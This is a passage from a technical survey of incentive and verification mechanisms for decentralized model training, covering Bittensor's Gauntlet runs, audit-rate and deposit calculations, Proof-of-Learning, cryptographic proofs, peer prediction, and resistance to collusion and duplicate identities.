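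Quinque and colleagues left CLASP out of the first release and demonstrated it only in a toy simulation. They assumed five layers with five workers each, losses of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and bad workers that raise the loss by 10%. Such a worker is easy to catch, because after 100 examples each worker has handled about 20 and the bad one's average loss is about ten standard errors too high. Detecting a worker that raised the loss by only 0.1% would take about 18,000 examples per worker at three standard errors. In the simulation, honest workers also looked better when they shared a layer with a bad one, because the examples they handle don't pass through the bad one. If CLASP set the payments, honest workers would therefore earn more when they shared a layer with a cheat.

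CLASP also needs accurate losses, which workers on the last layer compute and could misreport. Quinque and colleagues suggest checking a sample of the reported losses, or having those workers send enough of the model's output for validators to recompute the loss.

### What the runs leave open

The Bittensor runs show that anonymous workers, paid by a formula, can train a useful language model together. They are much weaker evidence that the formula makes workers behave well.

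Neither paper on subnet 3 contains an equilibrium proof. Lidin and colleagues don't define the workers' payoffs or calculate a best response, so there is no equivalent of the thresholds for $C$ under the distance rule. The IOTA paper reports simulations of stable equilibria, but they only examine how much payments fluctuate when validators check more or less often, and the simulated workers don't choose strategies.

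The runs also had no comparison group without incentives. The central model that Lidin and colleagues trained alongside Templar-1B differed in optimiser, hardware and who did the work, as well as in payments. To isolate the effect of Gauntlet, they would have needed to repeat the same open training with, for example, equal pay for every accepted report. Covenant-72B far outscored two earlier internet runs that admitted only approved participants, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, which scored 32.7 and 24.2 on MMLU. But those models had only 10 and 40 billion parameters and used different training methods, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of payments.

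The papers also don't report how many workers tried to cheat. The Covenant-72B run left out about three in ten reports, but that number includes good reports that arrived when 20 others were better. Readers therefore can't tell whether Gauntlet stopped every attack or nobody attacked.

All these runs used public text. Lidin and colleagues assume that each worker's data are a random sample from the same source, which justifies scaling all reports to the same length and scoring them on common test data. If the workers were hospitals or phones, honest reports would differ in length and direction, and worker 3's problem would return.

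### Miners with little room to improve

Paying by result is supposed to make workers look for improvements, but that effect seems to have faded in the large run. According to *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* in TAO Daily, a news site for the Bittensor community, the company said that workers had little room to optimise once they had paid for B200 GPUs, and that performance stopped improving the way it had in smaller runs.

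The company's own practice may have contributed. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, says that when the team noticed workers getting faster, it shortened the time they had to process data. This made training more efficient and the token estimates more reliable. But a worker who found a way to save time soon lost the time saved, while slower rivals had to catch up or drop out. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Workers have less reason to show what they can do if better performance leads to tougher targets.

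Between runs, Covenant AI replaced Gauntlet with a contest called Crusades. Workers submitted training code, and validators ran it on standard hardware to measure how much of the chips' theoretical capacity it used. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the winner received the whole prize, but this was only about 5% of the workers' usual payments because the subnet destroyed the rest. The TGIF recap reports that workers broke the first version of the contest within a day, so the company had to replace it.

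On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder and co-author of the first Gauntlet paper, of controlling a network that is presented as having no controller. Dare said that Steeves had suspended payments to the company's subnets and sold tokens to put pressure on it. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments. He had sold some of his tokens in the subnets, which changed their payments as any other sale would.

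On either account, a worker's pay depended on more than its score. Gauntlet sets each worker's share of the payments, but token trading affects the total and its value. The price of Bittensor's main token fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. A worker that rents GPUs in dollars could meet its participation constraint in the morning and fail it by the evening, even if its reports and rating stayed the same.

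Subnet 3 continued under the name Teutonic and paid for measured improvement in another way. *Teutonic-I 10B*, Dendrite Holdings' page for the resulting model, describes a contest that ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026. Workers trained complete models, starting from the current best one. To replace it, a new model had to achieve a loss at least 0.0015 lower on the same test sequences, at a significance level of 0.001. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 duels. At that significance level, luck should account for only about two of the wins.

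The final model has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, and scored 75.3 on MMLU compared with Covenant-72B's 67.1. But the developers chose the winner of the 191st successful challenge as the best model, even though 12 later winners passed the same test of measured improvement. They haven't named the 12 datasets they used or documented any check for benchmark questions in the training data. Workers chose their own training data, so some of the gain on MMLU could come from training on its questions.

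## Recomputing a sample of the work

Paying for measured improvement requires test data that represent every worker's data, and it rewards a copied report as long as the copy lowers the loss. A server can instead check whether a worker did its assigned computation, as IOTA's validators do. To limit the extra computation, the server checks a small random sample of the work and fines workers whose work fails the check.

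### Claims that cost money to verify

Economists call this problem costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies agreements in which one party privately learns an amount and the other can learn it only at a cost. Suppose a firm borrows money for a project and the lender can't see what the project earns. If the repayment depended on unverified earnings, the firm would always report whatever earnings required the smallest repayment, so the repayment must be a fixed sum whenever the lender doesn't verify. Townsend proved that, under the best contract of this type, the lender verifies only low earnings. The firm repays the fixed sum when it can, and otherwise declares bankruptcy, opens its books and pays less, as with an ordinary loan.

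Townsend also showed that verifying at random can leave both parties better off. If a firm saves 50 by falsely declaring bankruptcy and loses 100 if the lender finds out, the lender needs to verify only half of the bankruptcies. In federated training, no particular kind of gradient is more suspicious than the others, so the server samples from all reports.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, studied how to get honest reports without payments. Suppose a funder can give a computing cluster to one of three hospitals, and each hospital privately knows how much good the cluster would do there. In advance, the funder picks a favoured hospital and a threshold, say hospital A and 70. If B and C both report values below 70, A gets the cluster and the funder checks nobody. Otherwise, the funder checks the hospital with the highest report and gives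 it the cluster only if the report was true. Exaggerating can't win a hospital the cluster, because the funder would check the report and find it false. Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that every optimal rule is essentially a lottery over rules of this kind. In the same setting, Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, showed that the funder loses nothing by requiring honesty to be best even for a hospital that knows the others' reports.

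### How often to audit

When workers can put down deposits, the calculation is simpler. Let $s$ be what a worker saves by skipping the computation in one round, $D$ its deposit and $p$ the probability that the server audits the round. A cheat gains $s$ for certain and loses $D$ with probability $p$, so cheating doesn't pay if

$$pD \ge s .$$

If skipping a round saves a worker 8 and the deposit is 1,000, auditing 0.8% of rounds is enough to remove the gain from skipping. If recomputing a round also costs the server 8, its audits cost 0.064 per round on average. Without a deposit, the server can only withhold the worker's pay, so if a round pays 10, the server would have to audit 80% of rounds.

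The saving $s$ has to include every gain from a false report. If a firm saves 8 in computation and gains another 100 because the report harms a competitor, the server must audit 10.8% of rounds.

The server must choose which rounds to audit after the workers have committed to their reports, since a worker that knew the choice would work only in those rounds. It must also act on the results quickly, because it can take a deposit only once. Suppose it settles all audits after 100 rounds. A worker that skips all 100 saves 800, but at an audit rate of 0.8% it has only a 55% chance of being audited, so it expects to lose about 550. To deter it, the server would have to audit 1.6% of rounds. If the server waits longer than 125 rounds, no audit rate is enough, because the savings exceed the deposit.

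An audit compares a worker's report with its own true gradient, not with the other workers' reports. A worker that reports zero, copies the last update or amplifies its gradient fails the audit, while an honest hospital with unusual data passes and pays nothing. The charges for distance and length can't make this distinction.

### False alarms and missed cheats

Real audits make mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an audit fails an honest worker, and $\beta$ the probability that it passes a cheat. An honest worker then expects to lose $p\alpha D$ per round and a cheat $p(1-\beta)D$, so the condition becomes

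$$pD\,(1-\alpha-\beta) \ge s .$$

The table shows what this means when the saving is 8 and the deposit 1,000.

| False alarms | Missed cheats | Audit rate needed | Honest worker's loss per round | False fines in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 20% | 1.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 20% | 1.01% | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.07% | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| 5% | 60% | 2.29% | 1.14 | 11.4 |

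Missed cheats raise the audit rate, so the server has to do a little more computation. False alarms hardly change the audit rate, but they lead to fines for honest workers. At the lowest audit rate that deters cheating, an honest worker loses $\alpha s/(1-\alpha-\beta)$ per round on average. This loss doesn't depend on the deposit, because a larger deposit makes fines bigger but rarer. The server can raise pay by the same amount to compensate, though a small hospital may still not want to risk losing 1,000 to a false alarm.

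A second audit before any fine helps if the two audits err independently. If each audit has a 1% false-alarm rate and misses 20% of cheats, fining only workers who fail both cuts false alarms to 0.01% but raises missed cheats to 36%. The audit rate rises to 1.25%, and the honest worker's loss falls from 0.10 to about 0.001. But if a false alarm comes from a difference between the worker's hardware and the server's, the second audit will probably repeat it.

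### Why honest recomputations disagree

Computers round after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums among many cores, and different chips split them differently. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the same chip can give different results if it stores the same numbers in a different layout.

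An exact comparison would therefore fail honest workers. A server can accept small differences, but a wide tolerance leads to more missed cheats and a narrow one to more false alarms. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on both theoretical limits on rounding errors and errors measured in practice. The alternative is to make every machine round the same way.

### Proof-of-Learning

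*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a worker keep a record of its training for others to check. The worker saves the model every $k$ steps and records its settings, the examples it used in each step and a signature of those examples. A verifier loads a saved model, repeats the next $k$ steps and compares the result with the next saved model. It accepts differences up to a tolerance set in advance for the hardware, model and data.

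In each epoch (one pass through the data), the verifier repeats only the training steps that produced the $Q$ largest changes between saved models. If an epoch has $S$ steps and the worker saves the model every $k$ steps, the verifier redoes a share $Qk/S$ of the training. For example, with 1,000 steps per epoch and a model saved every ten steps, checking five changes takes 5% of the original computation. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record takes at least as much work as training, but other researchers have since attacked the scheme successfully.

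Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, aim to make cheating unprofitable, not to catch every cheat. They divide training into stages and fix the random choice of examples in advance, so that the worker and the verifier process the same examples in the same order. After each stage, the worker publishes a hash of its model. The verifier then picks stages at random and reruns them. To deal with rounding, Zhao and colleagues suggest high-precision arithmetic and a tolerance too small to allow any useful cheating.

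The worker is paid only at the end, so its pay can serve as the deposit. Suppose a task has 1,000 stages, the pay is twice the computing cost, a check catches a false stage half the time and no rival is racing to finish first. Checking 31 stages is then enough without any fine, by Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 6.1. If a caught cheat also pays a fine equal to the reward, checking two is enough, by Theorem 6.2. The number of checks needed hardly grows with the length of the training, which matters more than the exact number.

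Verifiers also need an incentive to check the work. If audits deter all cheating, a verifier can skip the recomputation, report "correct" every time, and always be right. Once verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again. Zhao and colleagues prove that if verifiers can report only success or failure, no pure-strategy equilibrium has both workers and verifiers acting honestly.

The proposed solution is to give verifiers something to find. The worker secretly trains some stages with one of two alternative random seeds, which does not harm the model, and commits to which stages these are. Verifiers earn a reward for naming the right seed and lose twice as much for a wrong answer. A guess is right only half the time, so guessing loses money on average. In the experiments, 20% of stages used an alternative seed, and each verifier checked 50 of 1,000 stages, which took 6.1% as long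 as the training. Five verifiers checked every task, so the total checking time was about 30% of the training time, even though each verifier checked only 5% of the stages.

### Two workers and a referee

In refereed delegation, the server gives the same job to two or more workers and investigates only if their answers differ. Arun and colleagues adapted this idea to neural networks. For example, the server would investigate if two workers trained for 8,000 steps from the same starting point and returned different models.

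1. Each worker sends hashes of 20 models saved along the way, one every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair that differ.
2. Both workers rerun those 400 steps and send hashes of 20 models saved along that stretch. They repeat this for the next 20 steps, which leaves one disputed step.
3. Each worker sends hashes of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
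4. The referee recomputes that operation, if necessary, and rejects the worker whose answer was wrong.

The workers redo about 5% of the training, and the referee needs about 1% of the computing resources needed to run the model. The server gets the right answer if at least one worker is honest, but no dispute arises if all the workers agree on a wrong answer.

Honest workers must get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of addition in every sum that rounding could affect. With RepOps, training a language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 chip and 374% longer on an older T4. Fine-tuning one with eight billion parameters took 126% longer on an A100 with more memory. The library handled only 32-bit numbers and one chip per worker. The server also pays at least two workers for each job.

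### Cryptographic proofs of training

A worker can also attach a cryptographic proof that it performed a specified computation. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the private inputs, and anyone can check it in milliseconds to seconds. Producing the proof takes more computation than checking it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the latest figures for producing proofs, which come from different hardware and settings.

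| What the proof shows | Model size | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The worker correctly performed a step of training a small add-on to a fixed model | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step |
| The same, tied to committed data and a stated policy | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step |
| The worker limited each example's influence and added the promised noise | Up to 11 million parameters | 0.3–8.5 seconds per example |
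| A finished model reaches a stated loss on examples the auditor chose | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41–131 seconds per test |

The times in the first row are about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. The proof systems work with exact integers from a finite set, many of them 256 bits wide, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A proof must also cover every intermediate value. For one such step on a model with seven billion parameters, these values take about 2.9 terabytes of memory, so the prover has to handle them layer by layer. Exact arithmetic removes differences between chips' results, but the worker first has to convert its model to the proof system's number format.

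The second row comes from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), where a laptop checked the proof of one step in 7.6 milliseconds. The last row describes *zkLLMPoT* (2026), whose proof shows how well a model performs. This makes scoring by loss verifiable, but the proof doesn't show how the worker trained the model or whether anyone did the work.

Sampling makes proofs cheaper. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that produce proofs only for randomly chosen parts of the training. In the earlier example, a proof that costs 1,000 times as much as the training would cost 8,000. An honest worker would rather lose its deposit of 1,000 than pay for a proof, so the server has to reimburse the worker. At an audit rate of 0.8%, this comes to 64 per round, eight times the cost of the training. With a deposit of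 10,000, the server needs a tenth as many proofs, and the cost falls to 6.4 per round.

### Random checks and peer prediction

When a server checks only some reports, Gao and colleagues recommend paying a fixed amount for the rest instead of using peer prediction, and they use a model to justify this.

Each worker in the model can pay a cost $c$ for a useful signal or use a free, worthless one that all workers share. With probability $p$, the server obtains a trusted report, which is noisy but unbiased, and pays the worker according to how well the two reports match. Otherwise, it either pays a fixed amount or uses peer prediction. With fixed pay, effort affects a worker's income only if the server checks, so honesty becomes a dominant strategy once

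$$p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[y_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[y_{\text{lazy}}]\big) \ge c ,$$

where $y$ is the payment after a check. This is the deterrence condition again, with the lost reward in place of the fine.

With peer prediction, the server has to make honest work pay more than coordinating on the free signal. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, for example, workers who all report the same hash-generated signs earn 0.5 per coordinate, while honest workers earn 0.18. Suppose a trusted report is as accurate as an honest worker's, so that in a check against it honest work also earns 0.18 and the hash signs earn nothing. If honest work costs 0.018 per coordinate, the two rules compare as follows.

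- With fixed pay for unchecked reports, $0.18p$ must be at least 0.018, so the server checks 10% of reports.
- With peer prediction for unchecked reports, honest workers earn 0.162 after costs and colluding workers $0.5(1-p)$. Honesty pays more only if the server checks about 68% of reports.

Gao and colleagues proved that fixed pay never needs more checks than peer prediction if coordinating on the worthless signal is an equilibrium that pays workers better than honesty when effort is free and nothing is checked. All the peer-prediction rules they examined meet this condition, though some do so only with a symmetric scoring rule. Fixed pay also gives a stronger guarantee, since it makes honesty each worker's best choice whatever the others do.

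The result depends on workers being able to coordinate on the free signal. If they had no way to coordinate, a good peer-prediction rule would need no checks. Gao and colleagues also count only the checks and ignore how much the server pays, which makes more sense when the rewards are grades or badges than when they are money. They also assume that a trusted evaluator can judge the same object as the worker, which is true of essays but not of gradients computed on private data.

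### Private data and invented data

All the methods that repeat a computation need the worker's data. Refereed delegation needs a second worker with the same data, which a hospital doesn't have. Proof-of-Learning lets a worker keep its data secret until the verifier asks for the examples behind a particular update. But by Jia and colleagues' formula, a verifier that repeats 5% of each epoch can expect to see 64% of the examples after 20 epochs.

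*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes audits for private data. Before training, each worker puts down a deposit and publishes a hash that commits it to its training examples. In each round, it also commits to its gradient before the protocol draws the computations to audit. A committee then repeats them using secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate on data that none of them can see. A worker that fails an audit loses its deposit.

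The committee's results never match a graphics chip's exactly. To set limits on the allowed difference, Su and colleagues run honest training steps on both in advance, record many percentiles of the differences, and add a safety margin. Limits set from 100 steps also held for later stages of training, other datasets and other chips. In tests on three kinds of model, the audits caught every reused, reversed or rescaled gradient and every gradient computed with flipped labels, and they passed every honest worker. They also caught attackers that knew the limits and adapted to them.

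These tests audited every report, so they measured how reliable an audit is but not whether the fines deter anyone. At a 1% audit rate, a worker faces about 100 audits in 10,000 rounds, so keeping its risk of a false fine below 1% requires a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000. A tester would need tens of thousands of audits of honest reports to confirm that rate. With five workers and a small image network, auditing 1% of the work was 98.6 times faster than auditing all of it. Su and colleagues assume that most committee members are honest and leave open how to pay them, so the problem of lazy verifiers remains.

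Even a perfect audit shows only that a gradient follows from the data the worker committed to, not that the data are real. A worker that flips its labels before committing therefore passes, though it would fail if it flipped them afterward. In the example with four workers and one parameter, worker 1's loss is $x^2$ and honest training settles at 1.25. If worker 1 invents records that give it the loss $(x+7.5)^2$, training settles at 0, which minimizes its true loss, and it passes every audit.

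Committing to data in advance makes this harder, because the worker has to choose its false records before it sees how training goes. A commitment also lets auditors ask about the data later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a model's owner first proves that the model came from the committed data and then answers auditors' questions with further proofs. An auditor could ask how many records are duplicates, but a careful forger would avoid duplicates.

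Trusted hardware is another partial answer. Some chips have a protected area that runs a program, hides the data from the machine's owner and certifies which program it ran. Xia and colleagues note that this is fast but requires trusting the chip's maker and the protected area's design. The hardware can replace the audit of the arithmetic, but the worker still supplies the data. A hospital scanner could sign each image at capture, and the protected program could accept only signed images. The server would then also have to trust the scanner's maker, and the hospital could still leave images out.

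## Limiting the damage from malicious and colluding workers

Charges, audits and peer prediction all try to make honesty each worker's best response, but this works only on workers that care about their payoff and act independently. A worker that wants the model to fail may accept the fine, and a group may profit from a lie that would lose money for a member telling it alone.

### Mixed populations

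*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) addresses both problems in a system of computers that store backups for one another. Besides Byzantine and rational computers, it allows for altruistic ones, which follow the protocol even when they would gain by breaking it. Treating all deviations as Byzantine would not work, because Byzantine guarantees need a limit on the number of deviating computers, and here every computer might gain by deviating. A federation in which every worker wants to pull the model towards its own data has the same problem. The design allows up to $(n-2)/3$ of the $n$ computers to be Byzantine and all the others to be rational, so 11 computers can include three Byzantine ones.

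Aiyer and colleagues make two assumptions that matter for federated learning. First, rational computers don't collude, and any that do are treated as Byzantine. Second, a trusted authority decides who may join, so nobody can join under many names. They had in mind 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 nonprofit organisations. A group of hospitals resembles these, but an open network such as Bittensor doesn't.

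Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, allow rational participants to collude. They use three definitions.

- An equilibrium is $k$-resilient if no member of a coalition of up to $k$ participants can gain when the coalition deviates together. A 1-resilient equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.
- It is $t$-immune if up to $t$ participants can do anything at all without lowering the payoffs of the others.
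- It is $(k,t)$-robust if no coalition of up to $k$ gains, even when $t$ other participants behave arbitrarily.

Resilience rules out even deviations that benefit only one member of the coalition, because that member might control or pay the others. Immunity covers people whose preferences the designer didn't expect. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared nothing, as selfish users would, but 1% of the hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) later adapted Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium, another concept that allows for coalitions, to populations with all three of Aiyer and colleagues' types.

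Federated training can't be exactly $t$-immune, since a Byzantine worker can always withhold useful data. Abraham and colleagues face a similar problem when participants jointly compute a statistic, and they accept any result computed with at most $t$ wrong inputs. They argue that a few wrong values barely change the mean or median of a large dataset. This holds for the median, but a single Byzantine value can shift the mean by any amount.

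### Paying a conspirator to defect

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022) use a reward to break up coalitions in *TRAP*, a protocol that lets computers agree on one value, such as the next block of a blockchain. On an open network, agreement normally requires more than two thirds of the computers to be honest. With $k$ rational and $t$ Byzantine computers, TRAP needs only

$$n > \max\left(\tfrac32 k + 3t,\; 2(k+t)\right).$$

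Seven computers can therefore include two rational ones and one Byzantine one. (The paper's own example has one rational and two Byzantine computers among seven, but by this formula that mix needs eight.)

Every computer pays a deposit and signs its messages. To make the honest computers disagree, a coalition has to sign conflicting messages, which are proof of fraud. A member that reveals this proof in time receives a reward taken from the other members' deposits. Suppose the coalition has two rational members, who would split a gain of 100 equally if it caused a disagreement. With seven computers, one defector is enough to stop the fraud, and the reward is twice the deposit. Any deposit above 25 therefore makes the reward larger than the 50 each would get from the fraud.

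Members submit encrypted commitments to defect before they can see whether enough others have done so. Otherwise a Byzantine member could wait for a defection and then claim the reward itself. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also prove that no protocol can withstand coalitions this large unless some members prefer to defect. Their result depends on knowing what a fraud is worth, and *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) notes that it holds only while the rational players' gains stay within the assumed amounts.

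A federated server could offer a similar reward to workers that conspire to distort the model. But a signed false gradient doesn't prove anything by itself, so the server would have to audit the accused workers before paying.

### What collusion does to the distance charge

Suppose the server uses Dorner and colleagues' distance charge, and $k$ of $N$ workers all shift their reports by $D$ in the same direction while the others agree with one another. The average moves by $kD/N$, which brings it closer to the colluders and further from the honest workers. Colluders also get back part of one another's charges. Each colluder's net charge is

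$$C D^2\;\frac{N-k}{N-1}\left(1-\frac{2k}{N}\right).$$

Now suppose the workers are rivals that estimate the same mean, and the honest ones trust the average. Each honest worker's squared error rises by $k^2D^2/N^2$, while the colluders know the total shift and subtract it. Comparing a colluder's gain with its charge shows that the lie is unprofitable only if

$$C > \frac{k}{N}\cdot\frac{k}{N-2k}.$$

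Setting $k=1$ gives the threshold for a single liar. The table gives the values for ten workers. The last column is the standard deviation of a worker's payment at that $C$ when all workers are honest and each report is a single number with normal noise of variance 1.

| Colluders | Net charge for each, in multiples of $CD^2$ | $C$ needed | Typical swing in an honest worker's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
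| 1 | 0.80 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.067 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0 | None is enough | – |
| 6 | −0.09 | None is enough | – |

Deterring three colluders takes 18 times the charge that deters one. Honest workers still pay nothing on average, but their payments fluctuate more. Joining the federation lowers a worker's squared error from 1 to 0.1, and a charge high enough to deter four colluders makes payments fluctuate by more than that benefit. With six colluders, each honest worker pays $0.13\,CD^2$ and each colluder receives $0.09\,CD^2$.

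Colluders do best by coordinating the direction of the shift. If three of them each added independent noise, a $C$ of 0.0375 would be enough to deter them.

The factor $k/(N-2k)$ in the threshold is also the smallest coefficient $\kappa$ that a robust aggregation rule can achieve with $k$ Byzantine workers. It becomes infinite when half the workers collude, because the server can't tell which half is honest. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) describes the same limit for sensors that send yes-or-no reports to a central computer. If each sensor has a 50% chance of being Byzantine and the Byzantine ones reverse every answer, the reports contain no information about the truth. If a smaller group always lies, a computer that identifies the liars can reverse their answers and use them. In some of the paper's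 simulations, Byzantine sensors therefore did more damage by making their reports as uninformative as possible than by always lying.

When neighbours charge each other directly, as in Chen and Wang's serverless method, a small coalition can be a local majority. In a ring of 100 workers, for example, three adjacent workers who distort their steps equally are 3% of the federation, but the middle one has the same $\Delta$ as both its neighbours and so pays nothing.

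Chakarov and colleagues' length charge doesn't reverse when colluders reach half of the workers, because it measures each report's distance from zero rather than from an average that colluders can move. If $k$ of the $N$ workers collude and lengthen their reports equally, each still pays $(N-k)/(N-1)$ of the extra charge. But a coalition of any size can collect money by shortening its reports.

### Deposits and clipping

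A worker can't lose more than its deposit. With ten workers, a $C$ of 0.025 and a deposit of 2, a lone liar's net charge is $0.02D^2$, which reaches the deposit at $D=10$. Its gain of $0.01D^2$ has no limit and exceeds the deposit once $D$ is above about 14, so any larger shift is profitable.

The charge alone would leave very long lies profitable, and the server can close this gap by clipping reports. If a report is more than 10 away from the reference point, the server moves it back to a distance of 10 before using it. A lone rival can then gain at most 1, for which it pays 2. The charge is still needed because lies shorter than 10 would otherwise cost nothing.

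Clipping at 10 also limits what a coalition can gain. If three colluders each shift their reports by 10, each gains 7 and pays 0.78. The server would need a deposit above 3.1 from each worker to make one colluder defect for a reward taken from the other two, as in TRAP.

A deposit limits the damage even from Byzantine workers, if the server excludes anyone who has used it up. Because the charge grows with the square of the shift, a deposit of 2 pays for one shift of 10 or for 10,000 shifts of 0.1. The small shifts have 100 times the total effect, but each moves the average by only 0.01. If a Byzantine worker with this deposit stays for $T$ rounds, its mean effect on the average is at most $1/\sqrt{T}$ per round. With clipping or robust aggregation alone, it could distort the average by the same amount in every round.

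However, honest workers' payments also fluctuate. At this $C$, the standard deviation of an honest worker's total payment is 0.033 over one round and 3.3 over 10,000 independent rounds. Many honest workers would lose a deposit of 2 by bad luck. The server therefore needs deposits several times larger, which also gives a Byzantine worker more money to lose on attacks.

### The reference point

A Byzantine report also changes what honest workers pay, because it moves the average that the server compares their reports with. Suppose four honest workers report 1, 3, 4 and 6. The table shows what all five workers pay, in multiples of $C$, when the fifth reports 3.5 (the honest average) and when it reports 10. A negative number means the worker receives money.

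| Fifth report and reference point | Reports 1 | Reports 3 | Reports 4 | Reports 6 | Fifth worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5, average | 4.6 | −2.9 | −2.9 | 4.6 | −3.3 |
| 10, average | 6.4 | −7.7 | −10.9 | −9.9 | 22.1 |
| 10, median | −1.3 | −11.3 | −12.5 | −7.5 | 32.5 |

The workers that report 1 and 6 are equally far from the honest average, so they pay the same until the fifth worker sends 10 and raises the average to 4.8. The worker at 1 then pays more, while the worker at 6 receives money for being close to the false report. If the server instead measures distances from the median, 4, the fifth worker pays more and the honest workers pay nothing.

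Before the server calculates the charges, it must exclude any worker whose deposit has run out. If it kept the fifth worker in the average but couldn't collect from it, the worker at 1 would pay $13.1C$ and the fifth worker would receive $4.9C$.

A median reference also makes collusion more expensive. With ten workers, three colluders each pay $0.78\,CD^2$ instead of the $0.31\,CD^2$ they would pay with an average reference, and four each pay $0.67\,CD^2$ instead of $0.13\,CD^2$. If the server charges by distance from the median but still trains with the average, the $C$ needed to deter three colluders falls from 0.225 to 0.09. If more than half of the workers collude, however, the outcome is worse than with an average reference. Six colluders each receive $0.44\,CD^2$, and each honest worker pays $0.67\,CD^2$.

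Honest workers with unusual data also pay more, because their reports no longer pull the reference point towards them. In the example with four workers and one parameter, worker 3 paid $17.3C$ per round under the distance rule although it never lied. If the server measures distances from the median, worker 3 pays $29.3C$. If the server also trains with the median, the model settles further from worker 3's optimum and worker 3 pays $55.3C$. A robust reference point therefore has a serious drawback for a server that expects very different hospitals to take part.

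### Duplicate identities

A person who registers several workers can act as a coalition without having to reach an agreement and with no risk that a member will defect. The table uses the numbers from earlier examples to show what a second identity is worth under several of the rules.

| Payment rule | What the owner does with two identities | With one identity | With two identities |
|---|---|---|---|
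| Distance from the average | Moves the average of nine honest workers by 1 | Pays $80C$ | Pays $34.7C$ |
| Length of the report | Worker 1 adds an identity that sends zero | Receives $1.3C$ | Receives $6.7C$ |
| VCG | Worker 1 claims the loss $100x^2$ twice | Total cost 1.875 if honest | Total cost 0.26 |
| Shapley value | Worker 1 sends its report twice | Receives 0.27 | Receives 0.41 |
| Leave-one-out value | Worker 1 sends its report twice | Receives 0.097 | Receives 0.107 |
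| Squared scores, as in Gauntlet | The best worker sends its report twice | 46% of the payments | 63% of the payments |

VCG makes honesty a dominant strategy for a single worker, but it does not prevent manipulation through false identities or collusion. If one worker uses two identities that both claim the loss $100x^2$, the server would still choose a model near zero if either identity left. It therefore calculates that neither identity changes much, and charges each only 0.13. Two different workers can also do this. If workers 1 and 4 both claim $100x^2$, the model settles at 0.03. Worker 1's total cost falls from 1.875 to 0.11 and worker 4's from 3.675 to 3.33, even though worker 4's true optimum is 0.5.

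A fixed fee for each accepted report rewards splitting one worker into many. Squaring the scores discourages splitting, but it doesn't help if the owner can send the same work twice, so Gauntlet also needs its assigned-data test. Payment in proportion to audited work neither rewards nor discourages splitting, since two identities have to do twice the work to earn twice as much.

Requiring a deposit for each identity ties up money, but an owner who is never caught recovers all of it. An authority that decides who may join, as in Aiyer and colleagues' system, keeps out duplicate identities directly.

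### Coalitions in peer prediction

Peer prediction has the same limit of one half for coalitions that relabel their answers, for instance by reversing every sign. If a share $\lambda$ of workers reverse their signs and the honest ones are right 80% of the time, honesty pays $0.36(1-2\lambda)$ more per coordinate than reversing, according to a formula from Witt and colleagues. With four possible answers, there are 24 equilibria in which all workers use the same labels, including the honest equilibrium, but a minority can't move the workers from one equilibrium to another.

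A smaller coalition can profit by agreeing on a signal that takes little work to produce. Suppose five of ten workers report signs generated from a shared hash, and the server scores each worker against a random peer. A colluder is paired with another colluder four times in nine and earns 0.5 each time. It earns nothing on average against an honest worker, so its expected payment is 0.22, compared with 0.18 if everybody were honest. If computing costs 0.018 per coordinate, four colluders are enough because they also avoid that cost. In a large federation, collusion becomes profitable when about 36% of the workers take part, or fewer when the saved work is included.

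These coalitions are also stable. Abraham and colleagues discuss a weaker standard, the coalition-proof equilibrium, which ignores a joint deviation if some of its members would then abandon it. This standard still counts these coalitions, because a colluder that returned to honest work while the other four kept colluding would earn only 0.10.

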